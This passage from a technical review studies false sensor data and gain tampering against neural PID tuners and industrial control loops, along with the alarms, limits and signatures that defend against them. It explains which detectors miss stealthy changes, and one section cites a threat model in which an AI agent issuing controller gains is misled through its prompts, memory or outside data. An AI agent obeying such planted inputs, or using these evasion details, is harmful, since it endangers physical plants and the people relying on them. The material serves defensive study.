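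The plant also makes instability unlikely. For example, if the controller took 20 samples per time constant, the plant would remain stable under proportional control alone up to $K K_p = 39$. If every reading arrived two samples late, the limit would still be above 12. A tuner with sensible limits on its gains might never come near these values, whatever measurements it received.

Under these conditions, the learned tuner did fairly well. Its PID controller reacted more sharply around the attacks than the predictive controller, but the conventional adaptive controllers strayed further, especially under the growing bias and the frozen reading. A comparison with an ordinary fixed-gain PID controller matters most for deciding whether the tuner adds to the danger. That controller was one of the intended benchmarks, but the study does not report in words how it compared.

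### No direct demonstration

A search of the research literature found no experiment in which false live measurements made a neural PID tuner destabilise its loop while a working detector raised no alarm, though such an experiment may exist. Garcés and colleagues did not run a detector and do not report that any of their tuned loops became unstable.

A convincing test would apply the same false signal twice, once with the tuner active and once with the gains frozen at their normal values. Any extra harm in the first run would come from the tuner. The test would also have to record the plant's true output, because a loop that closely follows a false sensor looks accurate in its own data. The researchers would have to keep recording after the measurements became correct to show that the second effect persists.

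Research on other learned controllers gives indirect reasons for concern. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) cites several studies in which small changes to the observations greatly altered a trained system's behavior. Neural tuners trained by reinforcement learning use the same kind of network and often the same algorithms. But in those studies the network usually chooses the action itself, whereas a tuner sets gains that the PID law then combines with the error. This makes the effect of a false observation on the actuator through the tuner less direct, and limits on the gains can reduce it further.

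Li and colleagues calculate guaranteed lower bounds on a learned system's performance when someone perturbs its observations. Training that penalised variable results as well as low average ones generally improved the guarantees, particularly against larger perturbations, but penalising variability too heavily made them worse. The guarantees cover total reward over a limited episode, so a loop could meet them and still be oscillating more and more widely when the episode ended.

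The guarantees also hold only if the combined size of all the perturbations in an episode stays within a limit. They would therefore be weakest against a constant offset, one of the most common sensor faults, because it perturbs every sample. By the usual root-sum-square measure, an offset of 0.05 over 100 samples has a combined size of 0.5, ten times that of a single reading off by 0.05.

Keeping a network's weights secret may not protect it much. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who knows nothing about the target network and has only recordings of the task performed safely, possibly by a different controller. For an industrial tuner, the equivalent recordings would be ordinary operating records from a similar plant. *ReLUSyn* (2021) concerns false data meant to avoid detection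 in systems that use neural networks for control.

Other evidence suggests that learning can make a loop more resistant to false data. In *DRL2FC* (2024), a learned controller kept the frequency of a simulated two-area power grid at its normal value. In one test, the load in one area rose by 0.01 units, and then a false step of the same size appeared in the other area's frequency sensor. The learned controller brought the frequency back to normal, but a finely tuned PID controller, an LQR and a predictive controller did not. The false signals were simple steps, pulses and ramps. The network also appears to control the grid directly instead of tuning a PID controller, so this is weak evidence that a tuner would help. The studies of perturbed observations are also weak evidence that a tuner would do harm.

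### Changing the gains directly

Experiments that change the gains directly show how much damage bad gains can do in the loop and how long that damage can remain hidden. Because these experiments leave out the tuner, they cannot show that false measurements would cause it to produce those gains.

Drones are a practical example, because many let the operator change the PID gains in flight. In *RouthSearch*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that two widely used flight control programs, PX4 and ArduPilot, do not check such changes sufficiently. Their search program simulated flights to find gain settings that made a drone behave unsafely, for example by leaving its path or going out of control. In 48 hours it found an average of 3,853 such settings, compared with 449 for an earlier tool.

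The study examined mistakes that an operator could make, not attacks. Some bad settings were within the ranges that the official documentation recommended. Earlier tools looked for a safe range for each gain separately, but Wang and colleagues found that the gains have to be judged together, as in the heated-pipe example. The boundary between good and bad settings also differed between flight modes and could be jagged, so a formula based on a simple model of the drone would misplace it.

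*Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) reports the same lack of protection in drone software. The control program normally rejects obvious errors in its settings, but it still accepted harmful changes after take-off. Changing certain settings, including gains of the PID controller for the drone's angle, could cause a gradually growing oscillation.

In other equipment, a change of gains may have no visible effect at first. In *Exposing the Invisible*, Alexakis, Drewniak and Konstantinou (2026) studied the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid. An inverter must match the timing of the grid's alternating voltage, which it does using a phase-locked loop, a small feedback loop with a proportional and an integral gain. The researchers assumed an attacker who already had the access to overwrite those gains once and did not need to watch the system afterwards.

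When the loop is at rest, its timing error is zero and the integral term holds the frequency correction the grid needs. Neither value depends on the gains, so if someone overwrites the gains at that moment, the loop's output doesn't change. The loop responds differently only when the next disturbance arrives, which could be much later.

The phase-locked loop multiplies each error by the gain before accumulating it, so a new gain applies only to later errors, whereas a new $K_i$ in the PID law given earlier can move the valve at once. The phase-locked loop's method avoids a jolt when a tuner makes a legitimate change, but it also hides tampering with the gain.

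The researchers tested this with a real controller connected to a simulated grid, using gain changes from a 20 percent cut to a threefold increase. The conventional loop showed no disturbance, and a detector from earlier research that monitors the timing error raised no alarm. They then redesigned the loop so that its internal resting values depend on the gains. The same kinds of change then triggered an alarm after about 0.8 to 1 second, most of which was a waiting time chosen to avoid false alarms.

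The harm depends on the grid. In simulations with a strongly resistive network, recovery from a sudden load increase took 0.1 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the settings of the inverter's frequency estimate and grid-support controls. On a weak grid, the loop could become unstable if the estimate was too slow or too fast. Alexakis and colleagues emphasise that tampering can degrade the inverter's response without making it unstable. They showed in hardware tests that the change can be hidden, but the evidence of instability comes from calculations on a model.

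### Gains that pass a stability test

In *Stable but Unsafe*, Eslami and Yu (2026) ask what harm could remain possible if a controller rejected any gains that would make the loop unstable. They consider systems in which an AI agent that acts on prompts, stored memory and outside data issues new gains during operation. An attacker might alter the gains on their way to the controller or mislead the agent into issuing bad ones. Authenticating the messages would stop the first attack but not the second, because the bad gains would come from the genuine agent.

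A conventional detector would not help in this arrangement, because its prediction model receives the same commands as the plant and so predicts the effects of the bad gains correctly. The only obstacle is therefore the stability test, which accepts the gains if every closed-loop pole has magnitude less than 1.

This test shows that every deviation eventually dies away, but not how large it becomes first. Suppose a car's heading error shrinks by 10 percent at each step. Its sideways error also shrinks by 10 percent, but each step adds the current heading error to it. Both poles are 0.9, so the loop is stable. If the car starts with a heading error of 1 and no sideways error, the sideways error peaks at 3.9 after nine steps. If both errors shrink by only 1 percent per step, the sideways error peaks at 37 after about a hundred steps.

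Transient amplification occurs when one deviation feeds another faster than either dies away. A loop whose deviations do not feed one another therefore has none, however close its poles are to 1. Eslami and Yu measure it as the largest factor by which any starting deviation can grow at any later time.

They estimate this factor with the Kreiss constant. If a force on the loop grows by a fixed proportion at each step, perhaps while changing direction rhythmically, the loop's response grows at the same rate in the long run. Dividing the size of the response by the size of the force, then multiplying by the growth per step (0.05 for 5 percent growth), gives a number. The Kreiss constant is the largest value this number can take for any such force. It is 1 if no deviation can ever grow. The worst transient amplification is at least the constant and at most 2.718 times the constant times the number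 of state variables.

Eslami and Yu tested their argument on a simulated vehicle with front and rear steering. The model has four state variables describing the vehicle's sideways motion, turning and roll, and the controller updates the steering every 0.05 seconds. They replaced the gains once and compared the two loops.

| | Original gains | Replaced gains |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pole | 0.854 | 0.908 |
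| Worst transient amplification | 3.07 | 244.3 |

The replacement gains passed the stability test comfortably, but the worst possible excursion was about 80 times as large as with the original gains. It peaked after one second and then died away. The Kreiss constant for the replacement gains was 125.4, which by itself put the amplification between 125.4 and 1,364. These gains were the worst that a limited random search found, so others could be worse.

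A real vehicle would not follow this curve to its peak. The simulation is linear, and Eslami and Yu note that the steering could reach its limits before then, leaving the vehicle largely out of control. The figure of 244.3 also combines speeds, distances and angles into one number, so measuring the angles in degrees instead of radians would change it. The result is therefore good evidence that a stability test can pass dangerous gains, but it is not a reliable measure of how far a car would leave its lane.

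The change was also large, at 97 percent of the size of the original set of gains, so a simple limit on how far the gains may move in one update could have blocked it. With a less strict limit, an attacker could still cause repeated excursions by replacing the gains repeatedly. The paper shows that the worst amplification is finite for a fixed limit on the poles and on the size of the change. As the permitted poles approach 1, the worst amplification can grow without bound if the plant allows one deviation to feed another in this way.

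### Gradual loss of margin

In a second experiment on the same vehicle, Eslami and Yu changed the gains slightly in a fixed direction at each one-second update. The loop became unstable after 138 updates in one direction and 149 in another, although their general bound guaranteed stability for only two. A stability test would have rejected the last update but accepted all the earlier ones, leaving the vehicle with almost no stability margin.

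About 55 seconds into the drift, the margin temporarily grew as the largest pole moved away from 1, so an operator watching the trend could have concluded that the new gains were an improvement. The pole moved steadily toward instability only after that.

The gains had moved by only 27 to 29 percent of their original size when the loop became unstable, whereas the single replacement had moved them by 97 percent and left the loop stable. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to stability unless the designer also knows how the loop responds to changes in that direction.

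These results only partly apply to PID tuning. Eslami and Yu write that their analysis extends to PID gains, but they tested an LQR with eight gains, which gives an attacker more ways to combine deviations than a PID controller's three. They also assumed that updates are far enough apart for switching between gains to be harmless, which a tuner that acts at every sample does not guarantee. The researchers inserted the gains themselves, without an AI agent.

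A neural tuner that adjusts its current gains, like the one Garcés and colleagues tested, could in principle produce the slow drift from a constant sensor offset alone. But that tuner also receives its current gains as input, and may have learned to stop moving them further once they are far from normal. Measuring a trained tuner's gains under a constant offset would show which of these happens, and Garcés and colleagues' simulation already has everything needed for this test.

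## What alarms check and what they miss

### Stealthy to which alarm?

Whether false data counts as stealthy depends on the detector, its alarm threshold and the period considered, so a claim of stealth has to specify all three. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, call an attack stealthy if the number a detector computes from the measurements never exceeds its alarm threshold. The same data might set off another detector, or the same detector at a lower threshold, and a detector that raises no alarm in an hour may raise one within a week. When Eslami and Yu called their replacement gains stealthy, they meant only that the gains passed a stability test at every update.

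Other researchers use a looser definition, in which an attack is hidden if it raises the alarm rate only slightly. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes this definition. This definition suits plants with frequent false alarms, where operators would hardly notice a few more.

Anand and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector and its threshold. This worst case is useful for comparing detectors but of little use for estimating how likely such an attack is.

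### Process limits and residuals

The simplest alarm compares a measurement with a fixed upper and lower limit. It needs no model, and operators understand it at once. But it usually reads the same sensor as the controller, so both respond to the same false reading. It also can't check quantities that have no sensor. In an example by Anand and colleagues, an operator measures the water level in the first of seven connected tanks, but the level that matters is in the sixth.

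A residual test checks whether a measurement fits the plant's recent behaviour by comparing it with a prediction. If a valve opens and the tank's level does not rise, something is wrong even if the level is within its limits. The prediction usually comes from an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant, receives the same commands and corrects itself slightly after every measurement. The residual $r_k$ is the measurement minus the prediction.

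Murguia and Ruths analyse two tests that start from the same quantity. For one sensor whose residual normally has standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$z_k = \frac{r_k^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With several sensors, $z_k = r_k^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}r_k$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the residuals normally vary together.

The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever $z_k$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. It judges each sample separately. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total,

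$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b),$$

raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and then starts again from zero. The constant $b$ must be larger than the number of sensors, which is the average of $z_k$ in a healthy plant. Otherwise the total would keep growing and cause false alarms. Because it adds up small discrepancies, CUSUM is better suited to small, persistent errors. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) covers a compromise between the two, a chi-squared test over a window of recent samples.

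### The price of a sensitive alarm

If the residual of a healthy plant is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it lies more than 2.58 from zero in 1 percent of samples. A threshold of 2.58 standard deviations, or $\alpha = 6.63$, therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At one sample a second, that is 36 false alarms an hour, or 864 a day.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose a fault causes a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the residual. With independent samples taken once a second, the average delays are roughly as follows.

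| Test | False alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample, threshold 2.58 | 36 an hour | 17 seconds |
| Single sample, threshold 3.64 | 1 an hour | 4 minutes |
| Single sample, threshold 4.39 | 1 a day | 48 minutes |
| CUSUM, $b=1.5$, $\tau=30$ | about 1 a day | about 1 minute |

When both tests raise about one false alarm a day, CUSUM detects this fault almost fifty times faster than the single-sample test. It has this advantage only if the shift lasts. A single large jump would set off either test at once.

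These figures also assume that residuals are normally distributed, which is only approximately true of real ones. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports scores of 0.832 on a water-treatment testbed and 0.615 on a water-distribution testbed, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. The paper attributes part of the gap to slightly non-normal residuals. Engineers should therefore count false alarms on their own plant's records before trusting a threshold from a formula.

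### Why the residual can be blind to the gains

A tank's level $x$ shows why a residual test may not react to bad gains. The plant and its observer follow

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + c u_k + w_k, \qquad \hat x_{k+1} = a\hat x_k + c u_k + L(y_k-\hat x_k),$$

where $u_k$ is the valve command, $w_k$ is a random disturbance, $y_k = x_k+v_k$ is the measured level with sensor noise $v_k$, and $L$ sets how strongly the observer corrects itself. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the observer's error $e_k = x_k-\hat x_k$:

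$$e_{k+1} = (a-L)e_k + w_k - Lv_k, \qquad r_k = e_k+v_k.$$

The command cancels out of the residual. Since the controller's gains affect the tank only through the command, the residual behaves the same whether the gains are excellent or make the level swing out of control. Eslami and Yu point out that this holds however large the swings become.

A false live measurement does not cancel. If the sensor reading is wrong by $\delta_k$, the equations become

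$$e_{k+1} = (a-L)e_k + w_k - L(v_k+\delta_k), \qquad r_k = e_k+v_k+\delta_k.$$

With $a=0.97$ and $L=0.3$, a sensor that suddenly reads 1 centimetre too high shifts the residual by 1 centimetre at the first sample. The observer then adjusts to the false level, and the shift shrinks to 0.09 centimetres even though the sensor still reads 1 centimetre too high. A residual alarm that clears by itself is therefore not proof that the sensor has recovered.

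If the false measurement has also caused a tuner to set bad gains, the residual may return to normal long before the gains do. An alarm log would then show a short incident that has ended, even though the loop is still badly tuned.

The exact cancellation requires a perfect model. If the observer underestimates the valve's effect by a tenth, a tenth of that effect stays in the residual, so large swings would be visible there. They would also be visible if the controller commanded more than a fully open valve can deliver and the observer did not account for this limit. In practice, a residual test may therefore react to a violent oscillation, but probably late and only because its model has become inaccurate.

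### Detectors that learn what is normal

Learned detectors use patterns from past data instead of the plant equations. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) describes one common type, the autoencoder. This network compresses many readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from those numbers. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs familiar combinations well, so a large reconstruction error suggests something unusual. Other networks predict the next readings, and the prediction error is used in the same way.

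The threshold again comes from normal data. *PhaseNet++* (2026) sets it at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal validation records, so it flags about 1 percent of those records. The rate may differ on later data. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examined two learned detectors that were fairly good at scoring attacks higher than normal operation. But with a threshold taken from normal training data, they flagged about 80 percent of normal moments in the test data, too many for the alarm to be usable in a control room.

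*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at fixed false-alarm rates. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to records from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The detectors made one decision every 30 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about three false alarms a day, and 1 percent means about 29.

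The table shows the share of disturbed moments that the best detector of each type flagged at the 0.1 percent rate. The classical detectors use conventional statistics, including principal component analysis (PCA), which models how readings normally rise and fall together.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
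| Control loop pushed toward instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The neural detectors' results on the simulator poorly predicted their performance on the real plant. Even the classical detectors almost entirely missed the artificial flow oscillation there. Kravchik and Shabtai had already found that PCA often detects attacks well if engineers prepare the data carefully, so a plant may not need a neural network.

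Blakely's comparison has several limits. The two plants are different processes, so the drop is not necessarily due to simulation. He chose the best of four classical detectors but the best of only two neural ones, which favours the classical group. The test periods lay within the training data. Most importantly for tuned loops, he added the disturbances to recordings, so no controller or tuner reacted to them. The percentages are also of moments flagged, not incidents detected. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds and flags 1 percent of moments during a long disturbance would raise an alarm about every 50 minutes.

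Some failures follow directly from what a detector measures. One of the classical detectors measures how quickly readings change. A constant offset doesn't affect the changes between samples, so this detector did no better than chance at detecting one on the real plant. It also scored a sensor stuck at one value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise. Detectors that compare levels easily detected the stuck sensor. All the detectors missed old readings substituted for current ones, because none checked how recent the readings were.

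The training records are another weak point. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies detectors trained on contaminated data. If a company trains its detector on the same records it uses to tune the controller, one altered data set could corrupt both the gains and the alarm meant to detect bad gains.

### When a growing oscillation becomes visible

An oscillation detector checks for swings that repeat at regular intervals. It may time the error's zero crossings or calculate how much of the signal's variation lies near one frequency. Either method can detect oscillation even when the loop stays well within its process limits, but it can't identify the cause, which might be the gains, a sticking valve or a machine elsewhere in the plant.

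Frequency analysis needs a stretch of data. Kravchik and Shabtai explain that it reveals slow attacks that an analysis of the raw signal over time would miss, but spreads a short event across so many frequencies that the event becomes hard to see.

In an unstable loop, the swings keep growing until an actuator reaches its limits, so they eventually exceed any alarm threshold below that level. If each swing is $g$ times as large as the one before it and lasts $T$ seconds, the time between the alarm and harm is

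$$t = T\,\frac{\ln(A_{\text{harm}}/A_{\text{alarm}})}{\ln g},$$

where $A_{\text{alarm}}$ and $A_{\text{harm}}$ are the sizes of swing that trigger the alarm and cause damage.

In the heated pipe with both plant readings wrong, swings grow by about 20 percent every 8 seconds. If they start at 0.1 degrees and cause damage at 10 degrees, the damage comes after about 200 seconds. An alarm on a process limit of 5 degrees leaves 30 seconds to act before damage. An oscillation detector that triggers three swings after the size reaches 0.5 degrees leaves about 107 seconds. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly an operator or a fallback controller can take over and how long the plant then needs to recover.

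This early warning requires swings that grow over several cycles. It would come too late for the one-second excursion of Eslami and Yu's vehicle. It would not come at all before a disturbance excites a resonance, or while gains drift without visible effect, as in the Rohrs counterexample. In these cases a monitor has to examine the gains before their effects appear.

### Gain histories and recomputed margins

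The cheapest addition is a log of every set of gains the tuner issues, with the time and the data it used. The log shows sudden jumps, slow drifts, and gains that stay shifted after someone repairs a sensor. Operators can also run a CUSUM test on the gains as well as the residual. These additions mainly require storage and someone's time to set the thresholds.

A log is better at showing when the gains changed than whether the change is dangerous. A healthy tuner can pass through gains that a standard analysis would reject, and the size of a change does not reliably show whether the loop will stay stable. Eslami and Yu's slow drift would have been visible in a log for more than two minutes before the loop became unstable, but they did not test an alarm on it.

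Eslami and Yu also suggest that the controller send the gains it receives back to their source. If the sent and received values differ, something changed them on the way. This check adds little overhead, but it needs a return path that the attacker cannot also alter.

To judge the effect of new gains, a monitor can recompute the loop's stability margin at every update. Eslami and Yu propose tracking

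$$m = 1-\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the loop's largest pole, and raising an alarm if $m$ declines. They would combine this with a limit on the worst transient amplification. Their vehicle shows why both are useful, since the gains that caused the large excursion reduced $m$ only from 0.146 to 0.092. For a model of this size the calculation is trivial for a computer.

These monitors are presented as preliminary ideas and were not tested. During the slow drift, $m$ rose before it fell to zero, so an alarm that looks only for a steady decline could react late. It would help to also trigger the alarm whenever $m$ drops below a fixed minimum. For a PID loop, the monitor should also check the largest amplification at any frequency, since an automated search for crashes almost entirely missed the resonances planted in BADControl.

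A recomputed margin is reliable only if the plant model used to calculate it is accurate. In the heated-pipe example with both plant readings wrong, a monitor that uses the tuner's model calculates a gain margin of 3.1 and approves gains that make the real loop unstable. The monitor's model must therefore come from separate data, such as data from a test that engineers ran when they installed the plant.

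Someone also has to keep that model up to date. For example, the right gains change as a heat exchanger collects dirt, and a monitor with an old model may reject the new ones. Even with a perfect model, a margin calculated for each set of gains cannot reveal instability caused by switching between sets, as with the cart on its track.

### Independent sensors and known test signals

A second sensor can reveal the lasting offset that an observer adjusts to. Suppose two thermometers each have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The noise in the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 degrees, and averaging 100 independent readings reduces this to 0.014. A false offset of half a degree would then be obvious, as long as the thermometers' ordinary calibration difference is much smaller.

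The two sensors must be independent. If both send their readings through the same network device, one intruder could alter both. The second sensor also costs money to buy, calibrate and maintain, and a disagreement between two sensors does not show which is wrong. A third sensor can settle that if the other two do not share a fault. Simple statistics justify comparing sensors, but the comparison checks only the measurements, so two accurate thermometers will agree even while bad controller gains make the temperature swing.

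Another check, called watermarking, adds a small signal to the actuator command that is available only to the operator's monitoring system. Genuine measurements should contain the plant's response to this signal, while old or invented readings normally would not. Watermarking therefore checks whether the readings are current, which none of Blakely's detectors did. The size and timing of the response also show how the plant currently reacts, which can help keep the margin monitor's model up to date.

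The signal has to be small enough not to spoil the product or wear out the valve, and a small signal takes time to detect. If it moves the measurement by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, a simple correlation test needs about 1,600 samples before the response is four times as large as its statistical uncertainty. At one sample a second, that takes about 27 minutes. Doubling the signal cuts the time to a quarter. A delay of several minutes may be acceptable for a room, but it is too long for an inverted pendulum.

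Test signals also reach the tuner, so engineers have to avoid high frequencies like that of the sine wave in the Rohrs counterexample. In *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, Russo (2022) mentions watermarking as a possible way to detect altered tuning data but does not test it.

### Checking the data before tuning

An engineer can check whether a tuning record describes a physically possible plant. In the heated pipe, the dead time is roughly the volume of water between the heater and the thermometer divided by the flow. If the pipe's dimensions and the flow give 2 seconds, a record that implies 1.1 seconds is suspicious. The heater's power and the flow determine how much the water should warm. These two calculations take a few minutes and would expose both errors that destabilised the loop in the worked example.

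The same check would reject the implausible plants in Digge and colleagues' theorem, but it would probably miss changes as small as those in Sasahara's tank example, because the plausible ranges have to be wide enough to allow for genuine wear and changes of load.

Russo argues that detection should combine such prior knowledge, which may be biased, with statistical tests that do not depend on it. One test asks whether the recorded commands help to explain the measurements. The engineer predicts each measurement from the previous one, first without the command and then with it. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sums of squared prediction errors in the two cases, the test uses

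$$Z = \frac{(E_1-E_2)/q}{E_2/d},$$

where $q$ is the number of coefficients that the command adds, and $d$ is roughly the number of samples minus the number of fitted coefficients. If the command explains nothing, $Z$ is typically around 1.

In Russo's example, the genuine record gave $Z$ values of 7, 29 and 233 with 15, 100 and 1,000 samples. When random numbers with the same statistics replaced the recorded commands, $Z$ stayed below 1. The false commands would have looked normal on their own. The test matters for tuning because such a record makes the actuator appear to have almost no effect, so a rule such as SIMC would give a very high gain.

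Two further tests examine the errors left after fitting a model to the record. One checks their size, since alterations unrelated to the plant's natural noise make the errors larger on average. The other checks whether neighbouring errors are correlated. They may be, because an altered measurement can affect two successive predictions, first as the value being predicted and then as the starting point for the next prediction. In simulations of a four-state plant, the size test easily detected small attacks that were not designed to evade it.

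The error-size test requires a good estimate of the normal noise, and an ordinary sensor fault can make a record fail any of the tests. Russo also produced simulated alterations that changed the fitted model considerably without any of the classical tests showing an anomaly. That attack could alter both commands and measurements; a separate, protected copy of the commands would leave the attacker only the measurements to alter. Passing every test therefore doesn't prove that a record is genuine, but the tests are easy to run and also catch badly planned experiments.

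### Signing measurements and gains

A digital signature lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Signing measurements and gain updates would stop an intruder on the network from replacing them unnoticed. If the signed message includes a timestamp or counter, the receiver can also reject old readings.

A signature does not show that the content is right, as with the misled AI agent in Eslami and Yu's study. A faulty sensor can sign a false temperature, and a dishonest supplier can sign a false record, so the margin and plausibility checks are still necessary.

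Secure versions of common industrial protocols are uncommon in plants. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, they have existed since the early 2000s, but upgrading a component to use them can cost as much as the component did originally. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on the barriers to adoption, based on interviews with plant owners and operators. CISA also worked with equipment manufacturers and standards organisations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026).

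Operators also worried about delay. Some protective messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and a slow device might miss that deadline if it has to sign each one. A tuner that updates its gains every few minutes has far more time, so signing gain updates should be easier than signing every measurement in a fast loop.

CISA recommends signing messages broadly and encrypting them only where secrecy matters. Signing alone leaves messages readable, but many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. For old equipment, a gateway can sign and check traffic between parts of a network, though messages beyond the gateway remain unprotected.

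The digital certificates used for the signatures expire, and operators feared that an expired certificate could block a critical safety message. For gain updates, the safer response is to raise an alarm and keep the PID controller running on the last verified gains.

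## Limits and guarantees that keep a tuned loop stable

An alarm responds only after a tuner has chosen bad gains, but a designer can also stop those gains from reaching the loop or limit the harm they do. Some of these protections work even if every measurement the tuner receives is false, because they rely on separate knowledge of the plant. Others work only if the false data are close to the true data, or if the controller still measures its error correctly.

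### Keeping the gains in a verified set

A small program between the tuner and the PID controller can replace any gains outside a permitted set with permitted ones. If every combination in the set keeps the real plant stable, false data cannot make the tuner apply fixed gains that destabilise the plant. This holds for any tuner, as long as neither the tuner nor anyone who falsifies its data can change the permitted set.

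Designers often give each gain its own minimum and maximum without checking the combinations. *Stability-preserving automatic tuning of PID control with reinforcement learning* (2022) simulates a tuner on a plant with a 10-second dead time. The tuner may choose a proportional gain up to 10, an integral time up to 15 seconds and a derivative time up to 10 seconds. With an integral time of 15 seconds and no derivative action, the loop becomes unstable at a proportional gain of about 4.6, less than half the permitted maximum.

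The researchers mapped the stable gains by simulating a test at every point of a grid with a spacing of 0.2. Over all three ranges, such a grid has almost 200,000 points. At 200 seconds per test, running them all on a real plant would take more than a year, so verification depends on a model, and the limits need some margin for its errors.

For the heated pipe, suitable limits are 1.5 to 3.5 for $K_p$ and 0.1 to 0.3 for $K_i$. Every combination within them has a gain margin above 2 and a phase margin above 45 degrees, which satisfies the Lund rule of thumb. The limits would reduce the unstable gains from the worked example, a $K_p$ of 8.26 and a $K_i$ of 0.94, to 3.5 and 0.3, which give a gain margin of about 2.3.

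The same limits exclude some useful gains. If the dead time really fell to 1 second, the SIMC rule would correctly give a $K_p$ of 5, but the limits would hold the gain below that and the loop would respond more slowly than it could.

Limits that are safe for a plant can also become unsafe when the plant changes. At the highest permitted gains, the loop stays stable if the plant's gain doubles, or if its dead time grows from 2 to 4.6 seconds. But the loop becomes unstable if the plant's gain rises by 60 percent and the dead time grows to 3 seconds at the same time. An engineer therefore has to check combinations of plant changes as well as combinations of gains.

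### Limiting how fast the gains change

Verified gains can still destabilise a loop if the tuner switches between them at the wrong moments, as with the cart on its track. Raising the cart's $K_p$ from 1 to 4 multiplies the stored energy by at most about four, and the derivative gain of 0.2 halves the energy every 3.5 seconds. If the tuner holds each gain for a little more than 3.5 seconds, the damping over two holds removes more energy than the one increase in $K_p$ between them can add, so the swings die away no matter when the tuner switches after each minimum hold.

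A tuner that has to change the gain faster needs a narrower range. The cart is stable under any pattern of changes, however fast, if

$$\sqrt{K_{\max}}-\sqrt{K_{\min}} < K_d,$$

where $K_{\min}$ and $K_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest proportional gains. With a derivative gain of 0.2, the tuner can move $K_p$ freely between 1 and about 1.4. With a derivative gain above 1, it could use the whole range from 1 to 4.

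A rate limit also slows a tuner that drifts toward bad gains. Eslami and Yu calculate how many updates a drifting loop is certain to survive:

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{1-\rho_0}{\kappa\,\alpha\,b} \right\rfloor.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the size of the loop's largest pole at the start, $\alpha$ is the size of each change, and $b$ is how strongly a change in that direction acts on the loop. The number $\kappa$ measures how much the loop's basic patterns of deviation overlap. It is 1 if they are fully independent and grows as they become harder to tell apart.

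For the simulated vehicle, the formula gives $0.146/(9.62 \times 0.002 \times 3.733)$, or two updates after rounding down. To guarantee a full minute at one update a second, a designer would have to make each change about thirty times smaller. The formula guarantees stability only for a total drift of 0.4 percent of the gains' original size, far less than the 27 to 29 percent at which the vehicle became unstable. A second estimate, based on how the largest pole first starts to move, is far more realistic but does not guarantee stability. It gave 116 updates for a drift that took 149.

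The formula gives a delay, after which a steady drift in the gains may still make the loop unstable. A rate limit therefore also needs a limit on the total change. Rate limits can also slow recovery. If $K_p$ may change by only 5 percent per update, returning from 3.5 to 2.5 takes seven updates. The controller should be free to return to verified gains at once, provided it adjusts the accumulated error so that the actuator does not jump.

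### Limiting temporary excursions

Gains can pass all these checks and still allow a large excursion before the loop settles. Eslami and Yu also show that no deviation can grow by more than a factor of $\kappa$ while the gains stay fixed. For the vehicle's original gains, $\kappa$ was 9.62 and the largest actual growth was a factor of 3.07. For the replacement gains that amplified a deviation 244 times, $\kappa$ was about 14,000.

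A rule that accepts only gains with $\kappa$ below 20, for example, would have kept the original gains and rejected the replacement. It would also reject some harmless gains, since $\kappa$ can be very large when two poles almost coincide, even if no deviation grows much. Directly calculating the worst excursion avoids these false rejections and is quick for a small model. Neither calculation accounts for the actuator's limits.

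### Falling back to a known controller

A fallback controller needs a rule for when to take over. In *Stability-preserving automatic tuning of PID control with reinforcement learning*, the plant first runs for one episode with a cautious, stable baseline PID controller chosen by the designer. The sum of the squared errors in that episode, $R_0$, becomes the benchmark. The tuner then proposes new gains for each episode and keeps them fixed throughout, partly because changing them at every sample could itself destabilise the loop.

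At every sample, a supervisor adds up the squared errors so far. It restores the baseline gains for the rest of the episode as soon as

$$R(t)=\sum_{s=0}^{t} e_s^2 > \lambda R_0,$$

where $\lambda$ is at least 1. The rejected gains also receive the episode's poor score, so the tuner learns to avoid similar ones.

This method needs no map of the stable gains, so it is practical for plants that nobody has modelled well. It does need a baseline that stays stable, and the baseline in the study's example is less cautious than the description suggests. On the published plant model, its gain margin is only about 1.26, well below the minimum of 1.7 that Skogestad and Grimholt cite. If the plant's gain rose by more than about 26%, the baseline that the method falls back on would be unstable.

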